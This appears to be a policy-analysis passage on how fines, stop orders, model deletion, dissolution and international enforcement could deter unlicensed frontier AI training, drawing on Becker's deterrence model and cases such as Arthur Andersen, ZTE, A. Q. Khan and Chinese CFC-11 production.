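Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best lawful use of their time and money. For a company, let G be the extra profit from the violation, F the fine, and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. A company that breaks the law keeps G if it escapes and G − F if it does not, so on average it makes

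(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF.

A company that complies makes nothing extra. Breaking the law therefore pays whenever G is larger than pF, and the fine deters only if

pF > G, or equivalently F > G ÷ p.

Suppose an unlicensed model would earn its developer $10 billion more than a licensed one, and the chance of a fine is one half. The fine would then have to exceed $20 billion to deter the developer.

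The daily fines in the bills before Congress would total much less than the $20 billion the example needs. A 90-day run would cost the developer $90 million at $1 million a day, or $1.8 billion at $20 million a day, the highest rate in any of the bills. Reaching $20 billion would take a fine of about $222 million a day. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Most of that revenue goes to costs, so the company could not pay it all in fines, but a fine of $1 million a day would hardly show in its accounts. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at that rate of revenue, a tenth of what the example needs.

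Nobody knows the value of G, the firm's gain from a violation. It could be close to zero for a run that slightly exceeds the threshold and very large for one that gives a developer a decisive lead. If the gain were $500 million, a fine of $20 million a day would be enough, because half of $1.8 billion is $900 million, which exceeds the gain. The proposed fines may therefore deter only the least serious violations.

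A daily fine also deters less as the training run goes on, because the developer compares the fines still to come with the value of finishing. At $20 million a day, a developer on day 80 of a 90-day run has $200 million left to pay and a model that is almost complete.

Delay weakens any fine. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, notes that it is always an advantage to pay a fine later, whereas someone facing prison may prefer to get it over with. If the company could earn a return of r a year on the money in the meantime, a fine that arrives after t years deters only if

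pF ÷ (1 + r)^t > G.

At 10% a year, a 32-month delay, as in the Seagate case, raises the necessary fine from $20 billion to about $26 billion. Cadence's 125-month delay would raise it to $54 billion. Legislators could solve this part of the problem by charging interest from the first day of the violation.

The simple condition assumes that a company cares only about the average result. Becker's fuller version accounts for attitudes to risk and predicts that a cautious offender responds more to a bigger fine, while one who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of being fined. Founders of AI companies have often taken large risks on an uncertain technology, so some of them may well be the kind who like risk.

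### Companies that cannot pay

No fine can take more than a company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. If A stands for the company's assets, the condition becomes

p × (the smaller of F and A) > G.

If a company has a one-half chance of having to pay a fine, no fine can deter it from pursuing a $10 billion gain when it has less than $20 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. A start-up that had raised $1 billion and spent $235 million on a training run of 10^26 operations would have $765 million left, so its expected loss from a fine would be at most about $380 million. It would also own the finished model, but a court could raise money from that only by selling a model the law was meant to keep from being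 trained.

Limited assets rule out a policy that looks attractive in Becker's model, which is to catch few offenders and fine them enormously. This would save money, because investigators are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. A 10% chance of a $100 billion fine has the same average cost to a company as a 50% chance of a $20 billion fine. But a company with $30 billion can't pay $100 billion, so its expected penalty would be $3 billion instead of $10 billion. Becker adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very large, which would lower the probability of conviction.

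A large developer could create this problem on purpose by training through a subsidiary whose only asset was a contract for rented chips. Shavell's remedies include making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, which would address this directly. Another is to require a minimum level of assets, though that excludes small companies that would have behaved well. Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no care at all if its insurer cannot monitor it.

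Shavell modelled accidents, and an insurer would be unlikely to cover a deliberate violation. A cash deposit might suit AI training better. Since an unlicensed developer would never apply for the licence, the law would have to require the deposit when a customer booked a large cluster, and the cloud provider would have to hold it.

Shavell also mentions prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose. It may be the only penalty that deters the people running a start-up that couldn't pay a fine.

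### Certainty and severity

Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. Of five studies of imprisonment that he found convincing, three detected no deterrent effect. One was of longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and the other two were of young people reaching the age at which adult courts handle their cases. In one of those two, young men thought their chance of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

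The other two studies did find an effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more for a third serious offence, people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term led people to pay overdue court fines. Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence does little to deter people, but that a short sentence can deter them if they expect to receive it.

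More policing had a clearer effect. In a randomised experiment, researchers roughly doubled police patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Tyler (2025) also ranks certainty of punishment as most important, followed by speed and then severity. Earnhart and Friesen (2014) acknowledge in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* that some laboratory experiments have found severity more important.

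For an AI law, this suggests that a legislature would gain more by paying for inspectors than by raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20. But the p in Becker's condition combines several probabilities, and Nagin warns that nearly all the evidence concerns the first of them, the chance of apprehension. If officials detect 80% of illegal runs, bring cases over 70% of those and win 90% of the cases, then

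p = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5.

Better monitoring could raise the first number to 95% and p would still be only 0.6.

Nagin also describes how street robbery rose sharply in Denmark after German soldiers arrested the entire police force in September 1944. Fraud changed less, probably because a visible police presence had never done much to prevent it. Unlicensed training inside an ordinary data centre is more like fraud, so an inspector who could read the logs might deter it, but a guard at the gate would not.

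### Measurements on companies

There is less research on companies, and its results are weaker. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched for every study of whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate offending, and found 265 that qualified. They calculated 25 average effects for different combinations of measure and study design. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

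Across the main group of ten studies, punitive sanctions on companies had an average correlation of 0.08 with lower offending, which could easily be chance. Two studies that followed companies over time showed a slight correlation with higher offending. Combinations of several measures had a small but significant correlation of 0.11 with lower offending across six studies. In a later analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016, in *What Works?*), the only single measure that significantly deterred companies was regulatory policy, which includes inspections, and its effect was inconsistent.

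These averages are poor evidence that punishment fails. Most come from fewer than ten studies, and the studies mix different offences and penalties. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies most, which can make punishment look useless or even harmful. But Simpson and colleagues found that the less rigorous studies usually reported stronger deterrent effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the averages suggest.

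Pollution research gives more encouraging results, partly because factories have to report their discharges. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. They compared each mill's monthly discharges with its permit and with the fines and inspections in its area. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year.

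Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined. They reacted almost as strongly as the offender, apparently because they believed the regulator was serious. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had a much smaller effect than an additional fine. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the wider literature in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations. According to a white paper by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), research suggests that a regulator's reputation fades, so one famous case may not deter firms for long.

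Threats without action seem to do little. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes a Norwegian trial in which audits reduced manufacturers' hazardous-waste violations by 15 to 23 percentage points, but telling manufacturers that audits would become more frequent did not. The regulator had relied heavily on warnings before, so companies may not have believed this one.

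Raising penalties can backfire where enforcement is weak. Earnhart and Friesen studied 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, measuring pollution as the ratio of each plant's discharges to its legal limit. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of penalties reduced pollution, and likelihood mattered more. Where enforcement was weak, raising either was followed by more pollution. They suggest that managers obey the law partly because they think they should, and that a small financial threat weakens this sense of duty without giving them a strong financial reason to comply.

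The best-known example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late, and late pick-ups roughly doubled. The centres abolished the fine in week 17, but parents kept coming late. Parents had apparently started to treat lateness as a service they could buy, and their earlier embarrassment did not return when the fine ended.

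A parent facing a $3 fine is very different from a company with a legal department, but the chemical plants showed a similar pattern. An AI developer could easily come to see a fine of $1 million a day as the price of training a larger model. If a legislature could not pass a fine large enough to deter developers, it might do better to prohibit unlicensed training without a fine and provide for orders to stop it.

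### Arthur Andersen and corporate dissolution

Dissolution takes everything a company has, so it is the largest penalty that Shavell's limit allows. If a developer were worth $500 billion and dissolution wiped out its shareholders, a 2% chance of dissolution would be an expected loss of $10 billion, enough to offset a gain of that size. But it would be hard to persuade the developer that the chance is as high as 2%.

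Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, is the standard example of a company destroyed by prosecution. In June 2002 a Houston jury convicted it of obstruction of justice for destroying Enron documents. Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited* reports that the court fined it only $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. But the firm had agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed the business. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs.

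O'Connell and Patry recount in *Andersen v. U.S* that the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not properly explained the offence to the jury. By then there was no firm left to benefit. A law that allows dissolution should therefore make the government wait until the appeals are over, and should have a court freeze the firm's model and chips in the meantime.

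Arthur Andersen could have avoided this outcome. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* reports that prosecutors had offered the firm a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they suspend the charges while a company meets certain conditions. The firm refused because it wanted the government to clear it completely. Companies don't always make the calculation that Becker's model predicts, even when their existence is threatened.

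After Arthur Andersen collapsed, many people argued that any conviction could destroy a large company. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives this as the usual explanation for the government's reliance on deferred prosecution. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff tested the argument on public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. He thinks prosecutors should convict more companies and reserve deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

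Prosecutors' caution may partly explain Markoff's result. If prosecutors offered agreements to the companies most likely to collapse, the companies they convicted would be sturdier. But his study shows that many large companies can survive a conviction. Andersen was unusual because its clients paid for its reputation for honesty and because the conviction took away its right to do its main work. An AI developer could probably keep most of its customers after a conviction, unless the conviction also took away a licence or charter it needed.

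The loss of 28,000 jobs at Andersen makes the threat of deliberate dissolution less credible. A government that hesitated to convict a company because of the side effects would hesitate even more to dissolve one whose models hospitals and ministries used every day. Suppose a developer puts its chance of conviction at one half and the chance that a court would then dissolve it at 1 in 100. The expected loss on $500 billion is $2.5 billion, well below the $10 billion gain. A smaller penalty could deter the developer more if it expected to receive it.

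### Stopping runs and deleting models

All these calculations assume that money can compensate for the violation. Officials may fear that a model will escape control or help someone build a weapon, and a fine paid two years later would not reduce that danger. By then, the company may also have become so rich or so useful to the government that nobody insists on collecting the fine.

Stop orders and forced deletion work on the gain instead. Let K be the part of the gain that a developer keeps even if it is caught. The fine then has to satisfy

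F > ((1 − p) × G + p × K) ÷ p.

If the only penalty is a fine, K equals G and the condition is the same as Becker's original. If a stop order succeeds, K is zero. The table uses the same $10 billion gain and assumes that a developer forced to delete its model has already earned $2 billion from it. It leaves out the money a stopped developer has wasted on compute. Including that money would make the fines in the last row slightly smaller.

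| What happens to a developer that is caught | Fine needed if p is 50% | Fine needed if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| It pays a fine and keeps the model | $20 billion | $11.1 billion |
| It pays a fine and deletes the model | $12 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Officials stop the run, and it pays a fine | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |

Fines under the current bills could reach the bottom right-hand figure, since 90 days at $20 million a day come to $1.8 billion. A fine of that size would be enough to deter firms if officials stopped at least 85% of illegal runs before they finished. But it would have to be a fixed sum, because a daily fine on a run that officials stopped on day 30 would come to only $600 million.

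Officials can stop a run only if they know about it, so stop orders depend on monitoring even more than fines do. Investigators can prove an old violation from bank records and witnesses, but they have only a few months to discover a current one. Judges would also have to decide quickly on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order could cost an innocent developer millions of dollars a day in idle chips. A time limit like the FRONTIER Act's 45 days for provisional orders would reduce that cost. An order would also do less damage because the developer could save its progress and resume later, but officials would have to secure the saved files to prevent an illegal run from resuming.

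The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to destroy models they trained on improperly obtained data. In the Cambridge Analytica case, which concerned data taken from Facebook users, it demanded the deletion of "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data, according to Locke Lord (2024). The FTC had earlier let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on disputed children's data (Weil, 2021).

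The clearest case is Everalbum, a photo app maker that the FTC gave 90 days to delete the models it had developed with users' data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so, according to Mintz (2024). The FTC later obtained similar orders against the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Its settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over the children's app Kurbo also required someone to swear to the deletion under penalty of perjury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains.

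These orders show that an American agency can make a company give up a model. They are weaker evidence that no copies remain, because the FTC relied largely on the company's word. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The companies in these cases had little reason to hide a copy of a photo-sorting model, but a developer with a $10 billion model would have a strong reason to hide one.

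Deletion also leaves the staff knowing which methods worked, so they could repeat the run more cheaply, perhaps in another country. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover any later model trained on the first one's output, whereas a FRONTIER Act order would normally cover only models trained largely on it. An AI statute should copy the FTC's phrase and have an official keep one sealed copy of the model until the trial is over, since the model may be the best evidence of how the developer trained it.

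### Concealment and relocation

Critics of severe penalties worry that they encourage firms to hide violations, and Becker's condition shows why. If hiding a training run lowers the chance of a fine from 50% to 40%, it saves the developer a tenth of the fine on average. That is $180 million for a $1.8 billion fine and $2 billion for a $20 billion fine. With $2 billion, a developer could pay for extensive false paperwork or a separate data centre to conceal the run.

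American paper mills reported their own violations every month, although the reports could lead to fines. Employees who intentionally filed false reports faced heavy criminal penalties, including jail, while the company paid any fines for the pollution. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of cheating and found that reported compliance did not change significantly when an inspector was present. The test can't rule out that some mills cut their pollution just for the visit. But the arrangement is sensible, because an employee who signs a false report risks prison to save the company money.

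Executives would be harder to deter from destroying training logs if unlicensed training carried the same 20-year prison sentence as destroying them. An executive who had already committed the first offence would risk little more by committing the second. A reduced penalty for self-reporting, like the one in export cases, would preserve a reason to come forward.

Firms may also relocate to avoid penalties. Gray and Shadbegian, cited by Shimshack and Ward, found that paper companies moved production towards states with looser rules. An AI developer could move faster than a paper company by renting chips abroad, but a law with extraterritorial jurisdiction would still cover engineers who stayed at home.

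A developer that moved its headquarters, staff and chips abroad together would be much harder to punish. Heavy penalties make such a move more attractive, but so does the prohibition itself. The move works only if a country with enough advanced chips is willing to host the developer. Export controls and equivalent laws in other countries would do more to prevent relocation than lighter domestic penalties.

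### From paper mills to AI developers

A few very rich AI developers differ from the companies in these studies in how much they could gain from a violation and how often they face the choice. A paper mill that exceeds its permit saves some money on filters and maintenance, and it makes the same choice every month. A fine of ordinary size can change that choice because the gain is small. The two-thirds reduction is therefore very weak evidence of how fines would affect a developer that expects to gain billions of dollars from a single violation.

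Regulators could also build a reputation with paper mills by fining a few and letting the others learn from it. This would be harder with frontier AI, where there may be fewer than a dozen developers and the first serious violation could be the one the law was meant to prevent. But developers in such a small group watch each other closely, and all of them would hear about the first stop order within hours. Officials could also station an inspector permanently in each developer's data centres, which no environmental agency could do for every factory.

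The findings about the certainty of punishment probably apply to AI better than those about the size of fines. Studies of both street crime and chemical plants support them, and they fit Becker's formula, in which a large gain from breaking the law (G) makes a high probability of punishment (p) more valuable. In AI, a high p may also reduce G. Developers often justify moving fast by citing what their rivals might be doing. A developer that trusted inspectors to catch those rivals would worry less about falling behind if it obeyed the law, so it would have less to gain from breaking it.

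## Cases in which states did not want to enforce their own prohibitions

Becker's condition assumes that a government wants to punish the violators it catches. Some governments have broken their own prohibitions or protected a citizen who broke them. Others have acted only after outsiders published the evidence, or have imposed a penalty and then withdrawn it.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and Article IV requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" these activities on its territory. In April 1974, a year before the treaty took effect, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that eventually employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, and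 some of its plants could switch from civilian products to weapons.

No Soviet prosecutor could have stopped the country's biological weapons programme, because its leaders had ordered it. An employee who reported it would have been revealing a state secret. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The programme stayed hidden even after April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

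Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account after he defected to Britain in 1989. He described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed this after he left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin banned the work that year, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to American and British visitors. No one who ran the programme is reported to have been prosecuted.

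Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no evidence of cheating. The staff of a secret government AI laboratory could easily make the same assumption about a rival country. The whistleblower rewards discussed earlier would not help in such a case, because the government meant to pay them would be running the laboratory. An informant would need a foreign state's protection, as Pasechnik did.

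### A. Q. Khan and his suppliers

Pakistan's government did not admit to any part in Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales of nuclear technology, but it protected him from punishment. Khan had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He took the designs home and became a national hero for his part in Pakistan's bomb. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had never properly received the summons.

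In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day without a trial. Khan spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan did not let American officials or international nuclear inspectors question him directly. A trial could have revealed how much the army knew, which gave the government another reason to avoid one.

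Later in 2004, Pakistan passed a nuclear export law with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Anyone who read only the law would have thought Pakistan had become strict, but A. Q. Khan, the country's most important violator, had been pardoned and was living at home.

Khan's network also depended on European and South African engineers, whom other governments could reach.

| Country | Defendant | Outcome |
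|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years in 2008, after an earlier trial had collapsed |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner | 50 months in 2012 |
| Switzerland | Marco Tinner | 41 months in 2012 |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner, their father | 24 months in 2012, suspended |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | 18 years in 2007, suspended, with three years of house arrest |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | 13 years in 2008, suspended |
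| South Africa | Johan Meyer | Prosecutors dropped the charges in return for his testimony |

Wisser received the longest sentence but served none of it in prison. The Tinner brothers' terms roughly matched the time they had already spent in custody, so neither went back. They had helped the CIA expose the network. In 2007, while Switzerland was prosecuting them as suppliers, its government ordered many of the evidence files in their case destroyed. It said the files included nuclear weapon designs, but it also refused to let prosecutors pursue the brothers for working with a foreign intelligence service.

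If a country protected a developer that had illegally trained a model, foreign prosecutors might similarly be able to prosecute only its chip brokers and cloud providers. The Khan cases suggest that these prosecutions could lead to some convictions but little prison time, and the developer would still have the model.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

China eventually enforced its own ban on CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. Its concentration in the atmosphere should then have fallen faster and faster as old foam released less of it.

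In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, mostly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably because of new production in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and staff at 18 companies admitted using CFC-11.

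Matthew Rigby and colleagues found the region in 2019 using air samples from a South Korean and a Japanese island, where the concentration jumped when the wind blew from certain parts of China. By running weather models backwards, they estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of this increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The eastern China increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and the researchers could not tell from these stations where the rest came from.

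China started a national inspection campaign in 2018, although officials maintained that the illegal production they had found was far too small to explain the measurements. Two studies in 2021 reported that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes by 2019 and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. The timing strongly suggests that exposure led to enforcement, but the measurements cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of factories stopping because they expected enforcement.

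The penalties were light. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam company 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, for using about 850 tonnes of CFC-11. It also confiscated about 1.4 million yuan in illegal gains and sentenced the manager to ten months in prison. The company lost about 2.1 million yuan, or one and a half times its gain. By Becker's condition, that loss would deter a similar company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above two-thirds.

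Pride and self-interest both made it easier for China to act against illegal CFC-11 production. The foam makers were small companies with no strategic value, and legal substitutes existed, so the government lost little by closing them. Chinese officials may also have wanted to stop the production earlier without knowing how large it was. An AI developer could be far more valuable to its government, and a training run emits no gas that could be measured from abroad, as CFC-11 was by a station on a Korean island. Outsiders also took about five years to notice the CFC-11, long enough for a dozen consecutive 145-day training runs.

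### The American rescue of ZTE

The US government imposed its most severe penalty on ZTE and then withdrew it. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran and settled civil charges that also covered shipments to North Korea. Its penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. ZTE then told BIS that it had disciplined the staff involved, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses.

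BIS put the order into effect on 15 April 2018. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. On 13 May President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business "fast", and that too many jobs in China had been lost. The two governments were negotiating over trade at the time.

In June the Commerce Department replaced the ban with a settlement. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted for ten years a compliance team chosen by BIS. The ban ended on 13 July, after 89 days. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but House and Senate negotiators removed the clause.

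ZTE was still punished. Its settlement cost more than four times as much as Seagate's, and it had to replace its entire board, which few companies have had to do. The Commerce Department could fairly argue that it got more from ZTE than it would have if the company had collapsed. But the case shows that a government might not carry out a threat to destroy a large company, even after the company has lied to it. An American developer facing dissolution would have far more political support in Washington than ZTE had.

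This possibility changes the calculation for a fine. Let w be the chance that the government lets a penalty stand. The fine then deters only if

F > G ÷ (p × w).

In the earlier example, the fine had to exceed $20 billion. If the developer also thinks there is an even chance of a political rescue, the fine has to exceed $40 billion. If w, the chance of no rescue, is only 10%, it has to exceed $200 billion. Unfortunately, w probably falls as the developer's gain, G, rises, because a model worth billions to its developer is often valuable to the government too.

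### Mechanisms and frequency

These four cases show how enforcement can fail even when a prohibition exists. A state can keep its programme secret from its own courts, and a president can pardon a scientist or trade away a penalty in a negotiation. The motive is unusually clear in the ZTE case because Trump stated his reasons in public. The claim that Musharraf feared what a trial might reveal is an inference, though a reasonable one.

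These four cases do not show how often governments are reluctant to enforce their own bans. One of the four eventually enforced its ban, but that does not mean a quarter of reluctant governments do. This section uses these cases because they are well documented and differ from one another. Nearly all countries stopped making CFC-11 on time, but hardly anyone remembers the ones that did.

The known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because a state that hid its programme more successfully would not appear among them. Biopreparat became public because insiders defected, and the CFC-11 emissions because a few monitoring stations happened to be downwind.

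### Reports and outside reviews

One remedy for reluctant enforcement is to make each government publish its prosecutions. This could embarrass a country that issues many licences but never charges anyone, but a government that is itself the violator can file a false report. From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, and the Soviet Union took part while Biopreparat, its covert biological weapons organisation, was still running. A report of zero prosecutions could also mean either that everyone complied or that the government did not enforce the law.

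Another remedy is to let outsiders review the law and how officials apply it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, conducts such reviews under its anti-bribery convention. Article 5 of the convention also forbids members to let economic interests or relations with another state influence a bribery case, which comes close to banning what happened with ZTE.

Britain tested that article in December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into payments by the arms maker BAE Systems in Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. The OECD's reviewers criticised the decision and pressed Britain to reform its outdated law. Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010, but nobody reopened the Saudi investigation.

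Reviews have more force when countries that fail them face consequences. In 2018 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that deals with money laundering and terrorist financing, put Pakistan on its "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business with a country. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of financing terrorism, after years in which similar cases had failed. Pakistan left the list in 2022. It had pardoned Khan, but it prosecuted a well-connected militant leader once its access to finance was at stake. The bar on chip exports suggested earlier could put similar pressure on most members of a compute treaty.

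### A duty to extradite or prosecute

The earlier treaty outline would oblige each member to extradite suspects or prosecute them, a duty found in many treaties on serious crimes. The best-known case on this duty concerned Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad who had lived in Senegal since 1990. Belgium asked for his extradition in 2005 under the UN Convention against Torture. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled that Senegal had broken the Convention and must prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016.

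The duty worked, but it took 11 years from Belgium's request and depended on Senegal having accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States and China are parties to the Torture Convention, but both opted out of the clause that allowed Belgium to sue. They would probably want a similar exception in an AI treaty.

Even a state that obeys the rule to extradite or prosecute can protect a suspect, because it only has to submit the case to prosecutors, who may decide that the evidence is weak. Germany would have easily met this duty in the Volkswagen affair, since it refused to extradite its citizens but prosecuted several of them. Pakistan could have met it by opening a case against Khan, and still pardoned him after the verdict. A compute treaty should therefore provide that a pardon granted before a sentence has been served counts as a failure to prosecute, and that such a pardon does not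 bind other countries.

### The "unwilling or unable" test

Article 17 of the International Criminal Court's founding statute requires the Court to leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable" to do so genuinely. The judges can find a state unwilling if it is trying to shield the suspect, if it delays without good reason, or if its proceedings are not independent. They can find a state unable if its courts have collapsed and the state cannot arrest the suspect or gather evidence. If a state does nothing, the Court can take the case without proving a motive.

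After Libya's 2011 revolution, the International Criminal Court let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief, because the government held him and its case was progressing. The Court kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the dictator's son, because a militia held him and the government could not get custody of him.

The International Criminal Court could not try anyone for unlicensed training, because its jurisdiction covers only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Neither the United States nor China has joined it. Negotiators could still use its test for whether a state is unwilling to prosecute. A compute treaty could let a panel decide whether a member was unwilling to act against a developer. If so, the other members could stop selling chips to that member or prosecute the developer themselves.

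Khan's case would be easy for such a panel to judge, because Pakistan pardoned him without a trial. ZTE's case would be much harder, because the Commerce Department did punish the company and the panel would have to decide whether $1.4 billion and a new board were a genuine penalty or a political favour. The panel would also need secret evidence from the state it was judging, and it could easily reach its finding after the training run had ended.

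### Prosecution by other states

Other countries can sometimes prosecute without waiting for a panel. They need some link to the crime, such as a citizen who took part or chips in their territory. Chemical weapons laws rely on a similar link when they cover nationals abroad. The prosecuting country also needs custody of the accused, and the suspect's government may retaliate.

In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Within days China had detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and President Trump had told reporters that he might intervene in her case if it would help him get a trade deal. In September 2021 prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges, and she and the two Canadians flew home at almost the same time. A country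 that arrested the head of a leading Chinese or American AI laboratory could expect similar treatment.

Government programmes are even harder for foreign prosecutors to reach. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for a serving foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. More junior officials can usually claim immunity abroad for official acts, except for some grave international crimes. A foreign prosecutor who had discovered Biopreparat could perhaps have charged a European company that supplied it, but probably not the Soviet ministers responsible for it.

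### Suits by private parties

A legislature could also let private parties sue when the authorities do not. The US Clean Water Act allows people harmed by pollution to sue the polluter after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the case.

Laidlaw, a South Carolina waste company, tried to use the exception that bars citizen suits when a state is already prosecuting diligently. When environmental groups announced that they would sue over mercury in a river, the company's lawyer asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw wrote the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and later imposed a penalty of $405,800. The US Supreme Court held in 2000 that the groups had a right to bring the case because their members had stopped using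 the river.

A similar clause would help against a regulator that had made a friendly deal with an AI developer. But American plaintiffs must show that the violation has injured them or is about to. People who liked to swim in the river could show this, but someone who fears that a model in a distant data centre may one day escape control would find it much harder. A rival company that had obeyed the limit and lost customers would have a better claim, and would probably understand the technology well enough to notice the breach.

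Private suits are weakest when the state is the violator. The American government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal military secrets, which may end the case. In a country whose courts follow the ruling party, a plaintiff would not expect to win such a suit.

### Exemptions for the government's own AI

Congress could exempt some training from the law, so that these remedies would never apply to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The House text of the bill excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of "catastrophic risk".

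If the Pentagon hired a developer to train a model for cyberattacks, the developer could argue that any danger comes from lawful federal activity, so the Secretary has no power to stop the run. The Act also defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so an agency that trained a secret model in its own data centre could claim that it does not operate in commerce. The first argument, however, depends on the activity being lawful. If another statute forbade everyone, including federal agencies, to train above a threshold, a secret run above it would no longer be lawful.

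The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks broader. Sanders and Casar describe a ban on development by any "person or entity", and their summary mentions no exception for the government. The ban still may not cover federal agencies, because American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" might cover an agency, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming federal agencies and their contractors.

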